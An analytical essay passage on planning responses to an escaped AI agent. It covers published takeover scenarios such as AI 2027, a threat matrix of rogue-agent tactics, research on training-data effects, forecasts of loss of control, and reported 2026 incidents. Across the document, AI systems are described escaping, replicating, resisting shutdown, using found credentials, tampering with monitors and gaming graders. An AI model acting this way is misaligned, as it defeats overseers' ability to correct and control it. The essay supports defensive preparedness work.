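*The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, asks whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor comes to dominate. It turns the answers into five scenarios with two endings each, so that policymakers can test their policies against all five. Two questions leave out a great deal. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, use 14 instead, each with three or four possible answers, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. They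 then remove combinations that contradict themselves and use experts' ratings to group the rest. A response team could never read that many futures. It can keep four in mind, but whoever picks the two questions also decides what the team will overlook.

### Four futures for an escaped agent

Suppose the company with the copied agent wants a small set of scenarios. In every scenario, the agent needs a computer to run on, and any password the company cancels stops working. The company picks two uncertainties: whether the agent hides or acts openly, and whether it pursues a narrow result, such as finishing its job, or lasting resources. The predictions below are invented, but each follows from its pair of assumptions.

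| Future | First day | First month |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet errand (hides, narrow result) | Little activity, all of it connected with the job | Stops when it has the result or runs out of ideas, and lets the hosting lapse |
| Noisy errand (open, narrow result) | Many failed attempts, and complaints from other organisations | Peaks within days, then stops when it succeeds or someone withdraws the job |
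| Quiet build-up (hides, lasting resources) | Almost nothing after the copying | Pays its bills on time, adds a few copies, and becomes active when the search relaxes |
| Open expansion (open, lasting resources) | New copies appear as fast as it can find room for them | Keeps growing unless hosts act together, and may threaten or bargain |

Suppose the company plans to cancel the passwords, watch its network for a week and close the case if nothing happens. That should be enough for most errands, but not for a quiet build-up. The company can't tell the two apart on the first day, but it might be able to when the next hosting bill is due, because an agent that has finished its job has no reason to pay for another month. The company could therefore ask the host now to report any payment, a step it might have missed if it had planned only for the future it considered most likely.

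In this grid, the Hugging Face attack was closest to a noisy errand, but the grid doesn't fully capture it. The agents barely hid, yet OpenAI overlooked the attack, so an agent can act openly and still go unnoticed. To an outside observer, the agents' search for credentials could have looked like an attempt to gain lasting resources. None of the four futures includes a thousand agents with separate jobs forming teams, and planners would have drawn a different grid if they had asked whether there would be one agent or many.

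### The published scenarios

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of increasingly capable AI systems. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human. Training has given Agent-4 drives to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. Agent-4 keeps doing its job rather than escaping. That job includes designing its own successor, which it tries to make loyal to itself. In one ending, the company keeps trusting Agent-4, and in 2030 the resulting AI systems kill nearly everyone. In the other, people find out in time and replace Agent-4 with a safer system.

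*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) keeps the same Agent-4 but has it escape in October 2027, when it realises that OpenBrain is about to replace it. It spreads across other people's computers and starts building Agent-5. The United States and China respond by jointly developing a superintelligence that stays on their side, and by introducing secure hardware that rogue systems can't use. Agent-5 concludes that a fight could destroy both sides and settles for territory in space.

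Agent-4 has the same goals and abilities in both scenarios, so these don't explain why it stays in one and leaves in the other. The scenarios differ in how much it would lose by staying. Agent-4 has the best computers in the world and a say in what comes next while OpenBrain trusts it, but would lose everything by staying once the company decides to replace it. A company that plans to retire a system it distrusts could therefore forecast that the risk of a breakout is highest between the decision and the shutdown, especially if the system can read the company's messages.

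Four shorter works also follow AI systems that escape. In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, a copy of a system called U3 escapes unnoticed while other copies keep working inside the company. In Gabriel Mukobi's *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, everyone learns of the escape at once. Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* describes a system, Clippy, that grows more capable after it escapes. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* is mostly about governments, and its escaped agents are a nuisance.

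| Scenario | Assumed goal | Ability | First moves | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, first ending | Research, influence, avoiding shutdown | Better than any human at AI research | Stays inside and shapes its successor | Nearly everyone dies |
| Ånestrand, Agent-4 | The same | The same | Breaks out, spreads, builds its successor | Negotiated settlement |
| Clymer | Control of the world | Writes almost all its company's code | Leaves secretly and works with the copies still inside | Survivors surrender |
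| Mukobi | Probably more computing power, wealth and influence | The best system at its company | Fraud, threats and attacks on infrastructure | Demands to the American president |
| Branwen | Its own reward | Improves rapidly after escaping | Raises money and takes over computers | Humanity dies within a month |
| Hammond | None in particular | Weak | Infects computers like an early internet worm | Governments take over networks and wall off the internet |

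The endings depend most on whether the system can become much more capable after it leaves. Branwen's system takes over enough machines to retrain itself. Clymer's system doesn't need to, because the copies inside the company continue the research on the company's own computers. Hammond assumes that shortages of data and computing power hold back even the leading developers, so an escaped agent has little chance of improving. Responders can investigate in the first month whether the escaped system can get enough computing power to train a new model, or only enough to run the one it has. Training a new model is much harder to hide from the companies that rent out computers than running an existing one.

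The scenarios also differ on what officials can safely do. In Branwen's scenario, governments try to shut down the internet. This causes a recession because businesses that obey have to stop operating, yet most of the infected networks keep running. Governments in Ånestrand's scenario decide that closing most data centres would cost too much, so they go after the most harmful agents first.

In November 2024, METR wrote a more analytical version about how copies of a leaked or stolen model might earn money, rent computers and multiply without human help. METR found no decisive barrier to the copies reaching a large scale. Its 2026 Frontier Risk Report looked instead at agents working inside the companies that made them. That is closer to what happened in July, when the agents ran on OpenAI's own machines and didn't need to pay for anything.

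A threat matrix that a security specialist published in 2026 has no storyline. It sorts what a rogue agent might do into six categories: discovering its surroundings, evading defences, acquiring resources, copying its model out, replicating, and persisting despite attempts to remove it. The format is the one security teams already use to catalogue human attackers. Most entries also include a rating of how much of the tactic AI agents have managed in tests, though many of those tests were at least a year old. The matrix assumes that the agent is hostile and capable, and gives no goal, dates or ending. It is useful for checking a plan for gaps. The agents in the July attack spent most of their effort in the first three categories, but a responder could not have predicted from the matrix that they would stop there.

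Several of these works share ideas, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Ånestrand built his timeline on *AI 2027* and drew on the four shorter works for ideas about the breakout. CFG gathered informal feedback from other scenario writers and names *AI 2027* among the projects it contacted. The scenario writers had also read the same arguments for instrumental convergence, as had the people who play the AI in exercises.

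### Dates that have passed

In Clymer's story, U3 releases engineered diseases in June 2026 and defeats humanity by the end of the year. Nothing like this happened, which is unsurprising for fiction, but some of the other works are worth checking more closely.

In Ånestrand's scenario, the first wave of rogue AIs appears in mid-2026, after a developer releases a sufficiently capable model that anyone can download. By November about 100,000 are running. Of these, 70 per cent are trying to earn money, 20 per cent are fighting cyberwars for governments, 7 per cent have miscellaneous goals and 3 per cent are trying to cause destruction. November 2026 ended without any public report of such a population. The lack of reports counts against the timeline more than it usually would, because in the scenario governments hurriedly set up teams to hunt the agents and the public briefly panics.

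His reasoning about goals doesn't depend on the date. Moneymakers dominate because people give them starting funds and because the successful ones can pay for more copies. The destructive group stays small partly because everyone tries to shut it down before the others. A forecaster facing many rogue systems could use this argument to predict which goals will be common from which ones fund themselves, without knowing anything about AI motivation. It is little help in predicting what a single agent that has just escaped would do.

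*AI 2027* describes no breakout in 2026. The first sign of trouble comes in January 2027, when OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, but can't tell whether it would try. Real agents were attacking outside companies six months before that date, with no apparent plan to survive. The scenario was more accurate about how such agents behave. It describes Agent-4 as a system that likes succeeding at tasks and treats everything else as an annoying constraint, which would also fairly describe the agents that attacked Hugging Face to score well.

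In February 2026 AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario had expected a score of 85 per cent on a widely used coding test by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the prediction. The 65 per cent figure comes from averaging whole categories. Weighting each prediction equally gives 75 per cent, but the group considers this a worse measure because nearly half the predictions were about computing power.

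They were grading their own predictions, but FutureSearch, whose forecasters had studied the scenario in advance and found it far-fetched, also concluded a year later that many of its specific predictions were close to reality. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median date for AI that could replace all of a company's programmers later during 2025, and then earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The scenario has a decent record on how fast AI improves, but hardly any on what a system does after people lose control of it, because those parts are set in 2027 and later.

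A scenario can also describe a mechanism correctly even when it gets the overall trend wrong. In Plateau, one of CFG's five scenarios, progress has stalled by late 2026, which plainly hasn't happened. But Plateau also has agents learning to trick the programs that grade them instead of mastering their tasks, and OpenAI's agents were trying to do that in July. Anyone who dismissed the scenario because it underestimated progress would have missed this more useful part.

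### Why detail persuades

Adding steps to a scenario makes it less likely to come true, even if each step is believable. Ånestrand's first wave needs a developer to release a capable model, people to send out copies of it, those copies to earn enough to cover their costs, governments to fail to stop them, and their number to reach 100,000 within months. If each step has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). For the sequence to have an 80 per cent chance, each step would need a chance of nearly 96 per cent.

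Adding detail to a scenario can't make it more likely, but readers tend to feel that it does. In 1982 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked professional forecasters at a conference to estimate the chances of events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because every case of it is also a case of the first. Yet the second group's average estimate was 0.47 per cent, and the first group's was 0.14 per cent. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

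A low probability for one scenario does not necessarily make its outcome unlikely. Rogue AIs could start to spread after a theft as well as after an open release, and Ånestrand lists other ways the spread might begin. If his route has a 33 per cent chance, the chance of a large rogue population by any route is at least 33 per cent. A critic who finds a weak step in *AI 2027* has shown that events probably won't follow that path, which its authors would mostly accept.

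Experiments suggest that reading or imagining scenarios changes people's judgement, sometimes for the worse. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and afterwards they thought the outcome they had imagined was more likely. Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, had specialists work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. The specialists found so many outcomes believable that the probabilities they assigned added up to well over 100 per cent, and their accuracy fell. The open-minded experts, usually the better forecasters, were affected most.

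Defenders of the method reply that scenarios are meant to widen attention and that nobody should judge them as forecasts. Some evidence supports this. Paul Schoemaker found that business students who worked with several contrasting scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which is usually an improvement because people's ranges tend to be too narrow. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on experts judging long-range investments in transport. The experts' confidence did not change on average. After seeing a single scenario, they leaned towards investments that did well in it, while those who had seen several leaned towards investments they could change later.

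So the number of scenarios seems to matter more than how well written they are. One vivid story is likely to narrow a response team's attention, while four sketchy ones may widen it. It would also be sensible to ask the team for its probabilities before it reads any scenarios. *AI 2027* has two endings but a single path before they split, so it is more likely to narrow attention than CFG's set. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario from the *AI 2027* team, avoids the problem differently, since according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo presents it as a proposal for what governments should do and not as a prediction.

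### Scenarios that AI systems read

Unlike earthquake scenarios, AI scenarios could affect what they forecast, because AI systems learn from enormous collections of text that include stories and forecasts about AI. In Branwen's story, the system comes across an old web page about AIs that turn on their makers and begins to consider that it might be one. *AI 2027* says that ideas from science fiction seem to influence how real systems behave.

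In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this. They trained four language models from scratch, each small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from the same text after they removed most material about AI and about sinister non-human minds, which cut the main training data by 9.3 per cent. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents describe an AI in a high-stakes situation, which behaves badly in the third model's set and well in the fourth's.

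The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of short situations, each with two possible actions. The bad action was always a tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, taken from a passage in *AI 2027*, the model had to choose whether to build a successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The first column of results below is for situations covered by the invented documents, and the second is for situations from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no documents.

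| Training text | Bad choices, covered situations | Bad choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The bad stories did modest harm, and only in the kinds of situation they described, while the good ones helped a great deal, even in situations they did not cover. In many of the good stories, an AI considers the bad option, rejects it and explains why. This may be why they worked better than removing the subject.

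Companies train their models further before releasing them, to make them helpful and safe. After a simple version of this training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary text still made the bad choice 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one first trained on good stories. The model first trained on bad stories also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to remove. But when they added the bad stories only near the end of the first stage, some of the harm remained after the later training.

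Some critics have said that scenarios like *AI 2027* should not be published, in case they cause what they describe. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* answers that the effect is real, but that the text usually has to be extremely prominent in training, with little or no later training to correct it. AI Futures Project has an obvious interest in that answer, but Tice and colleagues' experiment mostly supports it. They wrote an average of 2,780 bad documents for each situation, far more text than any single scenario contains. The improvement from filtering can't be attributed to removing scenarios in particular, since the filter also removed news, fiction and research about AI.

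The experiment measured choices between two written options, and the Mythos 5 replays showed that a model's answers can reveal little about what it does as an agent. The effect could still matter more after an escape than before one. Companies train their models on ordinary work and test them under supervision, so a model may have seen very few examples of an AI running on a stolen server except in stories, where the AI usually hides, multiplies and deceives people. An analyst could add imitation of these stories to the list of explanations for an agent's conduct. To test that explanation, researchers would need to put agents trained with and without the stories through the same simulated escape. Tice and colleagues have released their models, but these are too small to work as agents.

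## How much weight can expert probabilities bear?

Officials who have read four scenarios for an escaped agent will want to know how likely each one is. There are no past escapes to count, so any figure must come from judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for drawing probabilities from experts and combining them. Engineers and geologists use it for reactor accidents and volcanic eruptions, where data are also scarce.

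### Asking the question

An elicitation needs a question whose answer can later be checked, such as whether the copied agent will be running on more than one machine at noon on Friday. Whether it will "become dangerous" is too vague. Each expert writes down a probability alone, so that nobody simply defers to the most senior expert. The experts then read one another's reasons, usually without names attached, and may revise their estimates before the organiser combines them.

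A precise forecasting question can still leave out events that people care about. In a survey that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2028 and 50 per cent by 2030. On June 12, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this didn't count towards the question because both models had already been released.

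The best-known way of eliciting expert judgment is the Delphi method, which Olaf Helmer helped to develop in the 1950s. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used it in late 2025 to ask 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities" within five years at 21.5 per cent, assuming companies and governments added no new safeguards.

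That category includes AI systems that can deceive, hack or spread copies of themselves, but it also covers people who misuse such systems, so the figure is not a probability of losing control. A catastrophe could be a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, and two experts who gave the same number may have had very different events in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the results as summaries of belief. Their 95 per cent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent shows how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, but all of the experts could be wrong in the same direction.

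### Testing the experts

Delphi normally gives every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers only the organiser knows. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 test questions, and the truth falls outside eight of them. A well-calibrated expert would miss that many less than once in 2,000 such tests, so Cooke's method gives this one almost no weight. The method also rewards narrow ranges, because someone who answered every question with "between zero and a billion" would rarely be wrong but would provide no useful information. Volcanologists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat have used the method since the 1990s to advise the authorities on what the island's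 volcano might do next.

Test questions have to resemble the real question closely enough that skill at answering them carries over. Questions for volcanologists can draw on other eruptions, but loss of control has no finished cases. The Hugging Face attack can't test forecasting skill either, because anyone expert enough to join a panel on escaped agents has already read about it. There are many questions about how fast AI will improve, but someone who is good at predicting a model's mathematics score may have no idea whether an agent will hide.

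### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts put the chance that the copied agent will spread at 1, 10 and 50 per cent. The average of their estimates is about 20 per cent. An organiser could instead take the geometric average of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. The cube root of their product is about 0.104, which corresponds to a probability of about 9 per cent.

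| Three estimates | Average of the probabilities | Median | Geometric average of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 34% | 10% | 18% |

Suppose a company had decided to shut down its servers if the risk exceeded 15 per cent. The same expert estimates would lead it to shut them down under one method of combining them and leave them running under the others. The ordinary average depends heavily on the most worried expert's estimate and barely changes if the sceptic says 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The geometric average can be pulled down by one very confident sceptic.

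The arithmetic average of the probabilities makes sense if one expert is right about how the agent works and nobody can tell which. The geometric average makes more sense if all three roughly agree on how the agent works and their estimates differ mostly because of noise, and it has often done better on ordinary forecasting questions. Experts on loss of control disagree about how the agent works, which favours the arithmetic average. But an official can learn more from the three separate probabilities than from any combination of them.

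### Breaking the question into steps

Forecasters often find several small questions easier to judge than one large one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the question of whether AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070 into steps. He estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
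|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan and understand the world well enough to seek power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
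| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 per cent. When other researchers gave their own probabilities for the same steps, their totals ranged from a tiny fraction of 1 per cent to more than 70 per cent, with Thorstad near the bottom and Kokotajlo near the top. The exercise didn't produce agreement, but it showed which steps they disagreed about.

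The fifth step matters most to someone responding to an escape. Carlsmith thought that after a trillion dollars of damage, people would still have a 60 per cent chance of stopping the systems from taking over completely. His chain doesn't predict what the systems would do in the meantime.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is only correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which people easily forget. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems are hard to control. If they are, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90 per cent chance, and if they aren't, each has a 10 per cent chance. Taken alone, each step has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying those gives 12.5 per cent. The right answer is 36.5 per cent, because the first step happening would be strong evidence that the systems are hard to control, which makes the other two much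 more likely.

Yudkowsky also complains that people seldom write down a probability close to 100 per cent. Six steps at 90 per cent each multiply to 53 per cent, so a forecaster can get a low overall probability just by adding steps and being modest about each. Carlsmith's method is still better than a single unexplained number, because a critic can see which figure to dispute.

### How past forecasts turned out

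The largest test of expert forecasts about AI disaster, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began in 2022. It brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions about world events. They argued in teams for four months and were rewarded for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at about 0.4 per cent.

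By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on competition mathematics (MATH) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on exam questions across many subjects (MMLU) | 25% | 7.2% |
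| Score on understanding long texts (QuALITY) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. On these four results, treated as yes-or-no questions, the experts average 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, both much worse than always answering 50 per cent. But all four results came from the same surge in AI ability, so the errors are closer to one big mistake than to four separate ones.

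Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts had also expected green technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, and there they were further off. For example, they thought machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters thought 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The institute also found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on the short-range questions and their view of the long-range risks. Weighting forecasters by their record on questions like these would therefore not settle the dispute over extinction.

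Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend, so that rule may predict the speed of AI progress as well as a panel of forecasters does.

The institute later asked 22 people with opposing views on AI risk to find the questions whose answers would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent, and weeks of discussion barely changed either estimate. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap.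 METR found in spring 2026 that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't keep one going against a determined search, which isn't enough to answer the question yes.

Experts have continued to underestimate the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that opened on April 20, when the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time were those that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

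### Forecasts made before the July attack

Few forecasts from before July 2026 give a probability that an AI agent would escape control, and the closest ones are hard to score. In the panel's June survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event did happen, the median expert gave a one in four chance that it would come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about 15 per cent by that year. Cyberattacks were among the causes forecasters named most often. The Hugging Face attack was a cyberattack by AI agents, but it did far too little damage to count, so it neither supports nor contradicts the forecast.

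METR's forecast used the word "plausibly". If that meant 70 per cent and the July events count as a small rogue deployment, METR gets a good Brier score of 0.09. If it meant 30 per cent, the score is 0.49. If the events don't count, the two scores are reversed. Nobody can say which score is right. Ånestrand gave a date and a number of rogue agents for 2026 but no probability, so his timeline can only be marked wrong.

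An older survey was more accurate about the general pattern of events. Kilian and colleagues asked experts in 2022 to rate the likelihood and impact of 47 conditions that AI might bring about. The experts were more uncertain about a single powerful agent than about a world with many AI systems, and they worried about systems that seek influence. A response team that had prepared for many AI systems would have been less surprised by the events of July than one that had prepared for a single powerful agent. The survey did not mention message boards.

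### Cotra and Christiano

Cotra, who had begun the July investigation with the wrong idea of the agents' goal, published a forecast when the investigation ended in late August. She thinks the most advanced agents will likely be able, within six months (by the end of February 2027), to set up a rogue deployment that stays hidden inside an AI company and survives. She had also written that the July attack felt more than halfway to a takeover, so some readers thought she was predicting a takeover by that date. She added an explanation on August 30.

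Her forecast is about what agents could do, so it could be correct even if none of them tries. It will also be hard to check, because nobody will report agents that hide successfully, so three months without a report would be weak evidence either way. METR could test the claim by asking agents to set up a hidden deployment in a controlled exercise and having the company's security staff look for it.

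Cotra also described what the hidden agents might do next, which few expert forecasts cover. They would recruit newer and more capable models, try to make those models loyal to the group, and tamper with the company's monitoring. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents would come to control the development of later systems, and governments and armies might eventually depend on them. She gave no probabilities for these steps. Each step depends on the one before, so the early ones are much more useful to a security team than the last.

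Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. The next day he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). In lectures in Toronto in November, he went further and said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military.

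The OpenAI board member put no number on the three-year risk in that lecture, and said that there is neither a quantitative model nor a set of similar past events from which to calculate one. He thought the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast as they could. His other figures vary with the wording. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports that by mid-November he was putting the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent. He also gave perhaps 20 per cent for misaligned AI making normal life impossible within a year, counting collateral damage. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh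 Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) cites a one in three chance that AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down.

The November figures are consistent, since they make a takeover less likely than either the broader disruption or the existence of a system capable of one. The rise from 4 to 10 per cent in two months is harder to explain. Christiano said that over the same period he had raised the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from a half to about two thirds. Even if a takeover could only follow such an acceleration, this change would raise the 4 per cent to only a little over 5. The rest of the rise must come from other evidence or from a difference between the two questions.

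### The dissenters

Most forecasters give far lower numbers, although usually for a narrower event. Before the July attack, the panel's median expert put the chance of AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares these estimates with the median forecast of four leading AI models on September 10. At the other extreme, an AI forecaster run by FutureSearch gave a high figure, but for a question that defined misalignment unusually broadly, to include deliberate misuse and the erosion of democracy.

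| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's median expert | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | 0.3% |
| Four AI models | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | 0.47% |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | Next year | About 10% |
| FutureSearch's AI forecaster | Systemic damage from misalignment, broadly defined | By 2046 | 59% |

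Definitions explain only part of the gap. If half of the catastrophes Christiano has in mind would kill more than a tenth of humanity, his 15 per cent becomes 7.5 per cent. That is still 25 times the panel's figure, even though the panel was looking further ahead. The survey's timing doesn't explain much either, because the AI models' forecasts, made after the July attack, were nearly as low as the panel's.

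Some of the panel's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything so deadly could happen. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the 2026 incidents fell short of loss of control also supports a lower estimate. Infobae also reports Gizmodo's remark that urgency helps AI safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation.

The gap may also exist because the worried forecasters have seen more evidence. Christiano said that three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic going through private data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but couldn't publish the results. Elicitation works because experts exchange their reasons. A panel can't weigh evidence that a member isn't allowed to describe, and an official can't tell whether that member has seen such evidence or is only more pessimistic.

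### Questions about the next move

Nearly all these forecasts concern whether people will lose control, or how many will die. They would help a government decide how much to spend on preparation, but a team facing the copied agent needs to know what it will do by tomorrow. Experts could answer questions like these:

1. If the hosting company suspends the account on which an escaped agent is running, will investigators find the same model running on any other machine within 72 hours?
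2. The next time a company's agents reach the internet without permission, will any of them log in somewhere within 24 hours using a password or key that nobody gave it?
3. If an operator orders a misbehaving agent to stop and undo what it has done, will the agent take any further unauthorised action in its next 50 turns?

The question about the hosting company is closest to what responders need, and the hardest to settle. The judges would record a "no" if a copy was well hidden, so they should wait a few months and correct the answer if a copy turns up. The forecast could also be high even if suspension made no difference, because hosts may suspend mainly the accounts that look busiest, and a busy agent may be about to move anyway. Experts should therefore also estimate the chance of a move if the host leaves the same account open at the same moment, and responders should look at the difference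 between the two estimates.

The question about passwords can be settled without a loss of control, or even a serious incident. In May and again in July, OpenAI's agents used credentials they had found online, so forecasters have past cases to work from. If companies keep disclosing incidents as often as they did between July and October, a panel could build a track record within a year.

Speed is a problem for any human panel. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, whereas an AI forecaster can start on a question at once. The best AI forecasters are now about as good as people on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be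 due to chance. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year ago, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them, and most of the questions responders ask are conditional. Responders would also be unwise to rely only on forecasts from the escaped model.

This week, a company could use replays to test the question about the order to stop. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiment, such an order stopped most but not all copies of Mythos 5. The company could run 20 new replays, keep the results secret and ask its experts to predict them. That would supply the test questions that Cooke's method needs, on a subject much closer to an escape than mathematics scores. The company could then weight its experts before it had to ask them about a real escape.

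## How can planners choose a response when forecasts disagree?

Suppose the company has to act while three experts still put the chance that the copied agent will spread at 1, 10 and 50 per cent. Their disagreement matters only if it changes what the company should do. If one response would turn out tolerably well whichever expert is right, the company can choose it before the experts agree. Researchers at RAND began developing a method for finding such responses, called robust decision making, in the 1990s.

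### Starting from the plan

The usual method is to maximise expected value, which here means minimising expected loss. An analyst lists what could happen and gives each possibility a probability. For each response, the analyst multiplies the loss in each possibility by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the response with the lowest total. This works well for an insurer with records of thousands of house fires, but under deep uncertainty there are no trustworthy probabilities to use. Lempert (2025) warns in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that seeking predictions can then be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

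RAND's alternative grew partly out of an argument about computer war games. In 1982, as a British fleet sailed to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics at RAND challenged their colleagues to predict the fighting with the combat simulations they favoured. The colleagues declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. One answer is that a model too crude to predict a war may still help planners find which plans would go wrong, and under what conditions.

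Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, applied this idea to long-term policy in 2003, with sustainable development as their example. The method has four steps:

1. Planners list the responses open to them, what they want to achieve and what they don't know.
2. They work out how each response would turn out in many different futures, usually by running a computer model hundreds or thousands of times.
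3. They look for what the futures in which a response fails have in common.
4. They revise the response to cope with those futures and test it again.

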